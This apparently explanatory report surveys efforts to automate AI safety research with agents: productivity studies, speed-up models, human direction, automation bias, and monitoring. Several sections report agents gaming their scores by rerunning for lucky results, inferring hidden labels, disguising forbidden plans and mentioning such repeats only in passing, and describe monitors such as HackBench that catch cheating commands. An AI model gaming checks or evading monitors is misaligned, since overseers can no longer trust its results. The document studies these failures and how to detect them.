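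Each agent could ask a copy of itself to review its paper, and these reviews never recommended acceptance. They included most of the complaints that the human reviewers later made, but also many trivial ones, and the agents gave them all equal weight. When a complaint concerned the basis of an experiment, the agent usually added a caveat and kept the experiment. Both final papers had so many caveats that the human reviewers struggled to tell what the agents had found. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without reading them.

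Two questions are a small sample. Each reviewer also knew that an AI had written the paper and may have preferred their own team's approach. This possible bias probably made little difference, since the agents rated their own final papers below the standard for acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding software and saw nearly all the same failures.

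The agents did at least report their failures honestly, dropping attractive initial claims when the evidence contradicted them. The personas agent also produced a minor result that interested its reviewer. Training a model on harmful answers to a narrow set of questions can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that training it only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

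### Matching a recent discovery

Agents can fail even at tasks with a clear score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models failed at such a task.

Each model had to invent a way of training language models that would beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that paper or had internet access. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

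GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. But it made training much slower, and when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15%. That gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Owen and Bye found that Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs so that a lucky one would raise their score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

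Epoch AI's results probably differ from those of Anthropic's studies because earlier work had left less room for improvement. Chen and colleagues' agents started with untrained models that had obvious faults, and could adapt remedies from a large literature. Published methods for weak-to-strong supervision had recovered less than a quarter of the gap, so Wen and colleagues' agents had most of it left to close. Epoch AI's agents started from a method that was already strong. To match the human result, they would have had to come up with an idea as good as the one in the paper, because a score only lets an agent check the ideas it already has.

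By the time Epoch AI finished its report, newer models had come out that had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of all by partly rebuilding the human technique from memory, without mentioning where it came from. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several experiments went badly. Neither matched the original result, even though they had the idea to work from.

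## How much faster the work goes and what human direction adds

Anthropic's agents needed five days to beat methods that two researchers had spent a week tuning. But people had already chosen the problem and built the tests, and they still had to interpret the results. A whole project therefore speeds up less than the part an agent takes over.

### How the slow parts limit the gain

Suppose AI does a share p of the work s times faster. If the project used to take one unit of time, the automated part now takes p/s and the rest still takes 1 − p, so the whole project speeds up by

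1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

Under Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, the part of a task that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole task can go. Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 days, 60 of them spent writing code and running experiments. An agent that does this part 20 times faster needs three days for it. The other 40 days don't change, so the project takes 43 days. Even if the agent finished its part instantly, the project would still take 40 days.

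Somebody also has to check the agent's work. The table uses an assumed 15 days for this, or 15% of the original total, and compares automation with an assistant that makes every stage 1.5 times faster.

| Arrangement | Days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher alone | 100 | 1 |
| Agent does the 60 days of work 20 times faster | 43 | 2.3 |
| The same, with 15 days of checking | 58 | 1.7 |
| Assistant makes every stage 1.5 times faster | 67 | 1.5 |
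| Agent does the 60 days of work; assistant makes the rest and the checking 1.5 times faster | 40 | 2.5 |

Automation takes nine fewer days than assistance here, but it would be slower if checking took more than about 24 days. The approach in the last row is fastest because, once an agent runs the experiments, the researcher's own work takes up nearly all the remaining time.

Anthropic has already run into this limit. According to its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, human review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the company's code. Staff also had far more new ideas and tools than they could pursue. Claude now reviews every proposed change too, which saves some human checking. But when Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes, it missed roughly two thirds of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

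The size of p depends on the researcher. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work. Coding and debugging took a lot of their time. Planning the direction of research took relatively little, though a project's success depended on it. Some of their descriptions suggested that agents able to do the engineering could free up half their hours, which would at most double their speed. One of the eight warned that hours are a poor guide to the overall effect. For someone like John Wentworth, who might think for 20 days and program for two, automating the programming would hardly help.

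### One project sooner or many at once

An agent can raise a researcher's output without finishing any project sooner. Suppose the agent in the example is no faster than a person and needs the full 60 days. With 40 days of human work and 15 of checking, the project now takes 115 days, longer than before. But the researcher spends only 55 days on it and can work on something else while the agent runs. Over a few years, the researcher would finish about 1.8 times as many projects.

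Adding agents wouldn't improve on that, since each project would still need 55 days of the researcher's time. It could make each project bigger if the experiments can run side by side.

Whether a team gains more from finishing one project sooner or from completing more projects depends on why the work is urgent. A developer that has two months to decide whether to release a model needs an answer in that time, and ten more projects that finish in the fourth month won't help. A team that wants to test a model for 50 kinds of misbehaviour benefits more from completing many projects.

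### Adding human and AI work, or multiplying them

Some people think that most of the important safety work will happen at "crunch time", shortly before AI becomes dangerous, because AI will be able to do so much of it by then. If so, human research today would matter little. The 2025 forum post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* argues that this view assumes an additive model, in which solving alignment takes a certain amount of research and only the sum of human and AI contributions counts. If people contribute 10 units and AI contributes 990, doubling the human contribution raises the total by 1%.

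In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI's work, and the amount of good research depends on how well they do it. Progress is then more like human understanding times AI labour, so doubling human understanding doubles progress, however much AI labour there is.

The two models imply different priorities. If the additive model is right, people should concentrate on getting safe work out of future AI, or campaign for a pause to give the faster research time to happen. If the multiplicative model is right, they should do research now, because what they learn will make them better supervisors later. As an illustration, the post puts the later value of such work at ten times its value today. It also recommends working on ambitious ideas that the next AI model won't make obsolete.

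One reader agreed that people need to supervise AI well but didn't think they should prepare by studying their own favourite problem. The reader expected a shortage of expert supervisors to pass quickly, and a lack of good oversight methods, such as monitoring and debate, to hold developers up for longer. Better methods, the reader argued, would let a developer use more powerful models at the same risk of catastrophe, and would help with every research problem at once. The post's author replied that nobody can estimate that risk scientifically, and that learning to do so requires the research the reader wanted to put off. The reader answered that to treat two plans as equally risky, it is enough that a safety team is equally worried by them. That standard is workable, but it relies on the safety team's judgement, which is a reason to improve that judgement.

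Another reader said that language models amplify a person's competence or incompetence. This reader got useful answers only when asking about something they almost knew already, because otherwise they couldn't tell the right answer from the convincing wrong ones that usually came first.

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, also expects good direction to become more valuable as experiments take less effort to carry out. In three of its five research agendas, Africa's team said outright that it hadn't yet found the right precise questions. Africa expects AI to automate most well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months, but to make finding those questions only about twice as productive within 18 months. In the 100-day project, also halving the 40 days of human work would reduce the total to 38 days, including checking. Africa advises funders to stop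 paying for people who mainly implement other people's ideas and to look for researchers with good taste.

### What trials have measured

The best-known measurements of speed come from studies of software developers, whose work overlaps with the coding part of safety research. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers. They listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

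That result applies to the tools of early 2025. In a February update, METR (2026) reported on a second trial that began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with AI having made no difference.

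METR thinks the real gains were probably larger, because the developers who liked AI most were the least willing to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged participation. Developers who did other work while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

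The first trial may have had the same problem on a smaller scale. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Such trials work less well as AI improves, because people won't give up using AI for an experiment.

### What people report

Surveys are easier to run and give much higher figures.

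| Source | People | What they or the company reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff survey, 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 50% more productive |
| METR survey, February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Work worth 1.4 to 2 times as much, done 3 times as fast |
| Anthropic staff poll, March 2026 | 130 research staff | 4 times the output |
| Anthropic's internal measures, September 2026 | The company as a whole | No sustained doubling of progress due to AI |

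In its 2025 survey, Anthropic found that staff used Claude in 60% of their work. The 2026 poll asked people to compare working with Claude Mythos Preview to working without AI.

The figures are high partly because people are bad at guessing how long work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) knows of only one study that collected both guesses and measurements from the same people, its own first trial, where the guesses were about 40 percentage points too high. In METR's survey, seven people gave at least two answers of ten times or more. METR was able to check the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know about these errors, reported the smallest gains of any group. The sample is also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

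AI also changes which tasks people choose, so two people can answer honestly and give different figures for how much faster they work. In a May note, METR (2026) gives the example of someone who divides their time between documents and code changes. A document takes an hour. A code change used to take five hours, but with AI it takes one. In ten hours, this person used to produce five documents and one code change, and now produces five of each.

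- **The old tasks** used to take ten hours and would now take six, so the person is 1.7 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives the same figure.
- **The new tasks** would have taken 30 hours without AI, so the person is 3 times as fast.
- **The value** of the work has risen by something in between. If value is the square root of documents times code changes, it has risen 2.2 times.

People asked about speed in a survey will probably think of what they did last week and give the second figure. But much of that work may be things they would never have done by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, but Anthropic wouldn't have had anyone work on them for four years. METR calls tasks that people do only because AI has made them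 easy "Cadillac tasks".

Anthropic tried to avoid this in its 2026 poll by asking about projects people would have worked on regardless. It still expects that the true figure was somewhat lower than 4, partly because many respondents may not have thought about such subtleties. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure would mean Anthropic would be just as well off without AI if its technical staff could fit four hours of work into every hour. The rest of the title says this would radically shorten the writer's timelines, meaning the time until very powerful AI arrives.

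Surveys have influenced decisions about risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees when it judged, in February 2026, that its models couldn't easily replace junior researchers. By September it was using more kinds of evidence. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. Anthropic keeps many of these measures secret and admits they would be slow to show a recent change. METR, which tested the same model, suspected that Anthropic staff's earlier reports of a fourfold gain had been too high.

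### From eight times the code to less than twice the progress

A company's rate of progress can rise much less than its researchers' output. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Kwa (2026), at METR, estimated what this could mean for research. The estimate is Kwa's own, and some METR colleagues disagree with it.

Kwa's simplest model is multiplicative. It assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code, and that

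research output = √(code × everything else).

If code rises eightfold and nothing else changes, research output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times.

Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much code as before, which is more than Amdahl's law allows. Under that law, speeding up half the work can at most double the total, because the law assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks as before. If that were true, the staff would have run out of time for everything else once they had doubled their code. They must have used the extra code in place of other work, perhaps by running an experiment where they would once have thought for longer.

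Kwa then varied how easily code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers must be coding about 23 times faster to produce that much, while spending only 17% of their time on it. If code is a very good replacement, they are coding about four times faster and doing little else. This assumption makes surprisingly little difference to research output, which rises 2.75 times in the first case and 3.07 times in the second.

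Other assumptions matter more. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has grown similarly, the gain is about 2. Some of the code may also be of little value. Kwa mentions people at METR redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. On the other hand, the model assumes that AI helps only with code, which could make the estimate too low. Kwa settles on about 2.5.

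Research also needs computing power, which doesn't increase just because researchers work faster. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested allowing for this by raising the gain in labour to the power of 0.55. By that estimate, a 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output speeds up AI research and development as a whole by a factor of about 1.8, and researchers would have to become 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of progress. Anthropic's staff could therefore be well over twice as productive without doubling the company's pace of progress.

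All of this concerns a whole AI company. Safety researchers who spend most of their time on experiments might gain about as much, if they can get the computing power. But for someone who, like Wentworth, spends 20 days thinking and two programming, producing eight times as much code yields only about 1.2 times as much research in Kwa's simplest model.

### An agent that builds benchmarks

These figures measure how much people produce and how quickly, but not how the quality of the work changes when people give less direction. Li and colleagues tested that in an experiment called AutoBenchmark.

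Their agent, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, had to build a benchmark for other research agents. It had ten rounds to write and improve ten tasks. In every round it first had to supply its own solution that scored at least 0.9, to show that the tasks were possible. Muse Spark itself and a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, then each attempted every task once.

The agent tried to lower their scores, because a benchmark that every model passes can't show which one is better. The easy way to do that is to write bad tasks, so Muse Spark also judged whether each version was correct, feasible, useful and a real test of the intended skill. The next round started from the hardest version that had passed these checks. Two outside models, Nvidia's Nemotron and Claude Opus 5, also took the tests, but the agent never saw their results.

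When the agent worked alone, it also chose the subject. In the other runs, people chose the subject and gave the agent either one sentence about the aim or a detailed specification with a selected set of sources. The question in Rebuttal Bench is whether an author's reply to a reviewer deals with the reviewer's complaint. The task in Graveyard Bench is to propose research ideas, and ideas lose marks if earlier studies have shown them to be dead ends. The scores below are for the best version from each run, and lower is better.

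| Benchmark and direction | Muse Spark | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own choice, no direction | 90 | 80 | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench, one sentence | 84.4 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench, detailed direction | 43.5 | 39.1 | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench, one sentence | – | 75.4 | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench, detailed direction | – | 52 | 84.4 |

The benchmark that the agent built alone was nearly useless for comparing strong models. Muse Spark scored 100 on the benchmark's first three versions, and the judge rejected all three.

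Across the runs, the judge caught faults that the scores couldn't show. Some files that should have held only neutral evidence contained notes that gave away the answers. Some tasks used programming mistakes so well known that the models had probably memorised them. In one case the agent cited a textbook chapter but had saved only a university's home page.

One sentence of direction made little difference to scores on Rebuttal Bench, except Claude Opus 5's. Detailed direction roughly halved the scores of the two models in the loop and of Nemotron.

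A third benchmark, SilentTrain Bench, tests whether models can repair code that trains a model badly without producing any error message. The run to build it had detailed direction from the start but stalled, with Muse Spark still scoring above 92 after five rounds. Li and colleagues then split the run into two copies, one that continued alone and one that received three instructions from a person: make the tasks take several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and grade each repair by how the code behaves. Muse Spark's score fell to 64.2 with these instructions and 88.1 without them, while Nemotron's fell to 48.8 with them and 83.8 without.

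There was only one run of each kind, and each model tried each of the ten tasks only once, so a single task can move a score by ten points. Claude Opus 5's two scores on Graveyard Bench differ by less than that. The gap on Rebuttal Bench is more convincing because it is large for every model. The run without direction is hard to compare with the others because its subject also differed. The detailed specification always came with selected sources, so the runs don't show which helped more. The split run avoids both problems, so it is the best evidence that human advice helped, though it is a single case.

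### Why direction helped here and ideas didn't help Anthropic's agents

Chen and colleagues found that their agents did about as well without a researcher's starting idea as with one. The two results are compatible because people supplied different things in each case. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people had defined the failures and chosen the benchmarks for every agent, whether or not it also received an idea. The idea was only a suggestion for raising the score on those benchmarks, so an agent given a bad one could soon find out and try something else.

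Muse Spark had no such score for benchmark quality. Low marks from the models could mean that a task was hard or broken, and high marks could mean that it was easy or that the answers had leaked. In the specification, humans told the agent what was worth measuring and what a good test of it would look like. Chen and colleagues' agents all had that kind of help, so their experiment can't show what happens without it.

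This difference in the task probably explains most of the contrast, but the studies also differed in other ways. Muse Spark had ten rounds, while a team of Anthropic's agents could try around 150 methods, so a bad start hurt Muse Spark more. The two companies used different models. The advice on SilentTrain Bench came from someone who had seen what was going wrong, while Chen and colleagues' researchers wrote down their ideas before there were any results. An idea from a researcher who had watched the agents get stuck might have helped them too. Giving Muse Spark the selected sources without the specification, or a hundred rounds instead of ten, would show how much the specification and the number of rounds matter.

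Good direction can also save time. In the 100-day project described earlier, an undirected agent might produce something usable once in every three attempts, with each attempt taking three days to run and 15 to check. Three attempts would take 54 days, and the researcher's other work would take 40, for a total of 94 days, which is hardly faster than working alone. If spending five more days on a detailed specification made the first attempt succeed, the project would take 63 days.

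Early signs suggest that agents will need less direction as they improve. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, chose a bad next step. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared their answers with what the researcher had done. It rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen a good next step, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

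## How well people can check the work

As agents need less direction, people will see less of how the agents reach their results. A researcher working with an assistant can read the code before it runs, see which experiments failed, and know whether a good result came on the tenth attempt. If the researcher hands over the whole task, they mostly see the final output, such as a trained model, a score and a short paper.

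To interpret a result, a researcher may need to know how it was produced. Suppose a training method really closes 50% of the gap between an untrained model and a perfect score, and noise in the scoring has a standard deviation of five percentage points. If an agent tries the method ten times and reports only the best score, that score will typically be about 58%. A researcher who saw all ten scores would average them and get about 50%, but one who saw only the paper could check every number in it without finding an error.

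### Watching without noticing

Seeing every step helps only if people check the steps properly. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when they could check it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. All the students had accurate gauges, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention a problem, the students using it responded about 59% of the time, while students without an aid responded to the same problems about 97% of the time.

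Experts are less likely than novices to accept an AI system's wrong suggestion, but they still often do. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 45% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on this problem, called automation bias, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that it affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. They also found that people watch a machine less closely when they have several other things to do.

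Safety researchers usually have more time than pilots and can rerun an experiment, so these figures won't apply directly. But the conditions are similar, because the assistant is usually right and the researcher is often doing something else while it works. After approving 200 sensible commands, the researcher also has little reason to study the next one. A researcher who approves every step may therefore catch fewer errors than one who makes a few careful checks.

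Those checks are most useful just before later work builds on a result. In the benchmark experiment by Li and colleagues, the agent was trying to make Rebuttal Bench harder. One version was the hardest of the run so far, but it failed the AI judge's check that the tasks were feasible. The agent went back to an earlier version and later produced a harder one that passed. If the judge had checked only the final benchmark, the agent might have spent several rounds building on tasks that nobody could do.

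A safety team can also measure its reviewers' attention by planting mistakes. Airports do this with baggage scanners, which sometimes show the screener a fake image of a weapon. A team could put a known error into one in every 50 pieces of agent work and count how many its reviewers catch, which would at least show whether they are still reading the work.

### How agents gamed their scores

Reviewers have good reason to keep reading, because agents in both of Anthropic's studies sometimes raised their scores in ways the researchers hadn't intended. In the weak-to-strong study by Wen and colleagues, the agents found patterns in the data that happened to go with right answers, built on the luckiest of many training runs, and used the scores they got back to work out some of the hidden labels.

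On the coding task, the agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. This defeated the purpose of the experiment, because the weak teacher stood for people supervising work that they can't test. The score didn't show whether a student had learned from the weak teacher or an agent had found the answers some other way.

The researchers had predicted none of this. When they blocked one shortcut, the agents found another. Limiting how often an agent could submit answers helped only when the limit was around ten submissions in hundreds of hours. With any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully.

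The team had also set aside test questions that differed from the training questions, such as harder programming problems. On mathematics and coding, some methods that relied on shortcuts passed these tests because those questions contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets, as they did when they moved two methods from chatbot replies to mathematics and code.

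In the ten-failures study, Chen and colleagues looked systematically for cheating and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, an agent built training data to imitate a benchmark and tried to get it past the reviewer, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating.

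Most of these attempts failed. None of the 39 methods won, and only one reached the top three on its leaderboard. That one was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well.

Rerunning an experiment is good practice if researchers report the average or all the results. An agent that gets credit only for its best score has a reason to rerun the experiment and report only the best result. A team could remove much of this incentive by ranking methods on their average score over several runs.

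Clear rules also seem to reduce cheating. In early trials, Li and colleagues found that agents rarely cheated when their instructions explicitly forbade it. Chen and colleagues gave their agents explicit rules and had AI reviewers enforce them, which may be one reason they caught so few cases.

### What the safeguards catch

Chen and colleagues needed several safeguards because each one leaves a gap.

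| Safeguard | What it protects against | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the method's description before any result | Changing the explanation to fit the result | Resubmitting the same method until it gets lucky |
| Reviewing the code against the rules and the description | Forbidden data, and steps the description leaves out | A forbidden plan with an innocent explanation |
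| Isolating the held-out test | Training on the test, or tuning a method to it | Harm that the test doesn't measure |
| Reviewing the agents' records afterwards | Cheating that shows only in an agent's reasoning or earlier attempts | Whatever the reviewing model misses |

Freezing the description works like registering a medical trial before it starts. The system later publishes the agent's original text, unchanged, beside the result, so an agent whose prediction was wrong can't claim to have predicted the result.

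Two AI reviewers then read the code before any training. One checks that the code follows the rules. The other compares the code with the description and rejects the method if they differ in any important way or if the description omits something another researcher would need to repeat the work. Approval applies only to that exact code, to prevent an agent from getting a harmless version approved and then running a different one.

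Chen and colleagues relied on the operating system to keep the agents away from the held-out test data. This is safer than an instruction not to look, which works only on agents that obey it. But a held-out test becomes less independent each time people use it to make a choice. For each failure, the team took the leading methods and picked the one with the best held-out score to try on larger models and in Petri's conversations. That score was then no longer an unbiased estimate of how well the chosen method worked. Petri provided the cleaner test because the team had not used it to choose anything.

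After each run, an AI monitor reviewed every agent's record, including its written reasoning. The records were too long to read at once, so the monitor read them in parts and combined what it found. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each suspicious record in full to check whether the agent had cheated.

Claude Opus 4.8 also did the research and reviewed the code, so the researcher and the reviewers probably had some of the same blind spots, a problem that Bowkis and colleagues warn about.

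People couldn't have read all 1,601 methods, which would take one person 40 working weeks at an hour each. For all ten failures, the methods also became more complex as the agents went on, so those at the top of a leaderboard tend to take longest to understand. Wen and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, and suggest training agents to make their work legible.

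Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. A misaligned model sabotaging safety research would have more reason to hide its actions, so the safeguards' success against careless cheating is little evidence that they would stop such a model.

### Finding one bad command among hundreds

The figure of 39 includes only the cheating that the monitors found. Li and colleagues built HackBench to find out how much such monitors miss. It contains 169 records in which an agent doing AI research cheated. The records come from 13 research tasks, including one based on Wen and colleagues' weak-to-strong problem.

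In 41 of the records, the agent had cheated on its own. Li and colleagues made the other 128 by taking real records and having an AI model insert cheating. The model also changed the later output wherever the cheating would have affected it, so that a monitor couldn't find the insertion just by looking for contradictions. Two other models checked each altered record, and people decided the cases where the two models disagreed.

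A typical record is about a million characters long and contains 264 commands, only one of which is part of the cheating. A monitor has to identify that command by number. This usually requires understanding the task, because training a model on a certain file may be proper unless the file contains the test questions.

Li and colleagues measured precision, the share of flagged commands that were part of the cheating, and recall, the share of cheating commands that the monitor flagged. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. They calculated all three measures for each record and then averaged them across records, so a model's average F1 can be lower than both its average precision and its average recall.

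| Monitor | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70 | 73 | 65 |
| Muse Wonder | 68 | 65 | 61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 | 69 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59 | 55 | 52 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 33 | 32 |

These scores understate how useful the monitor is to a person who uses it to decide what to read. Suppose a record has 264 commands, one of them a cheat, and the monitor flags that one and two harmless ones. Its precision is 33%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is only 50, but the person has to read just three commands to find the cheat. Recall matters more than precision here, because a false alarm takes a few minutes to check, while a missed cheat may end up in a published result. On average, even the best monitor missed more than a quarter of the cheating commands in a record.

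Claude Opus 4.8, the model that Chen and colleagues used, found 55%. If their review had also caught only 55% of cheating methods, the true number would be about 71 (4.4% of the total) instead of 39. This comparison is very rough because their monitor only had to detect that an agent had cheated, which is easier than finding the exact command, and it had a special procedure for reading long records.

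HackBench may also make monitors look better than they are. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to search for natural cheating, so the benchmark leaves out any that the model missed. Every record in it contains cheating, so it can't measure how often a monitor would flag honest work as cheating.

A monitor's false alarm rate matters a great deal when cheating is rare. If 40 of 1,600 records contain cheating, a monitor that catches 75% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the honest records will flag 30 records with cheating and 78 without. A person then has to read 108 records and won't see the ten cheats that the monitor missed. This is still far better than reading all 1,600, as long as the person stays alert after the first few dozen false alarms.

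### How far outside reviewers trust the checks

The researchers in these studies mostly checked their own agents. Outside reviewers have examined the broader question of whether a company's tests and monitoring would reveal that its models are dangerous. The answer affects automated research because the agents doing it are copies of the same models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight claims to argue that harm from misaligned models is unlikely. The claims cover what the models can do in secret, how they are inclined to behave, and whether Anthropic would stop the harm in time. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

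Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

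So METR trusted the conclusion more than the methods behind it. That may be enough for one generation of models, but limited ability becomes a weaker reason for confidence with every new model. A developer that wants to give agents more of the research will need better evidence from the other claims.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which put them in much the same position as someone reviewing an agent's finished paper. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR made small changes that didn't alter its conclusions.

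In March, METR (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, since a model might notice that it was being tested. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. In its original review of the February report's section on automated research, METR (2026) said the section didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

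By November, METR had much more access to Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Others benefited less from the extra access than METR did because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

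Access alone won't answer these questions because, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the benchmarks. Held-out tests would help, as they did with Chen and colleagues' agents, especially if an outside group wrote the tests and the company never saw them.

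## Which kinds of work gain and which fall behind

Agents need a score to optimize, so they mostly work on problems that people already know how to measure. Anthropic, for example, gave its agents ten alignment failures that had public benchmarks. That was a sensible choice, but if every team makes it, research on measurable problems will grow much faster than research on other problems.

Suppose a team splits its time equally between scored and unscored problems and solves ten of each a year. Agents make the scored work ten times faster, while an assistant makes the unscored work 1.5 times faster. The team now solves 100 scored problems and 15 unscored ones a year, so scored work rises from half of its output to 87%.

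This does no harm if the problems are unrelated. But perhaps a developer can act on a training fix only if it also has a threat model showing that the fix matters. The team then has 15 usable pairs and 85 fixes without a threat model. It would do better to spend 87% of its time on the unscored problems, which would give it about 26 pairs, although 100 fixes would look more impressive in a grant application.

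### A forecast of what speeds up first

The same imbalance could arise between safety research as a whole and capabilities research. Wehner (2026), in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, forecast the order in which ten fields of AI research will become ten times faster because of AI. A field reaches this point when it makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in ten with the tools of January 2026, even if it isn't fully automated. Wehner gave no dates, and expected the order to be much the same for any speed-up between two and 30 times.

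Wehner imagines two futures to show why it matters which kind of research speeds up first. In one, capabilities research becomes ten times faster in 2030, but alignment research doesn't speed up until 2032 and is far behind by then. In the other, safety research speeds up in 2030 while capabilities research is still short of computing power, so researchers solve key safety problems before capabilities research takes off in 2032.

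Wehner rated each field from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where 10 means that AI can speed it up most easily. Wehner skimmed papers and read AI-written reports on each field's daily work, then combined these ratings with ones from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving the human ratings 5/3 of the weight of the AI ones. A field's score is

sum of (weight × rating) ÷ sum of weights.

The table gives the average rating for the five fields on each side.

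| Factor | What earns a high rating | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback quality | Success and failure are easy to recognise | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Labour or computing | More labour helps even without more computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Engineering or insight | The work is mostly routine engineering | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Task length | Tasks are short | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
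| Company incentive | AI companies want to automate the field | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Scheming | A misaligned AI has little reason to sabotage the work | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Data | AI can learn from many papers and much public code | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |

These are the resulting scores:

| Field | Side | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (the software that lets a model act as an agent) | Capabilities | 7.35 |
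| Efficiency of training and use | Capabilities | 7.09 |
| Producing and selecting training data | Capabilities | 6.22 |
| Post-training (the later stages of training) | Capabilities | 6.21 |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Safety | 5.93 |
| AI control | Safety | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 5.53 |
| Pre-training (the first and largest stage) | Capabilities | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | 4.76 |
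| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.04 |

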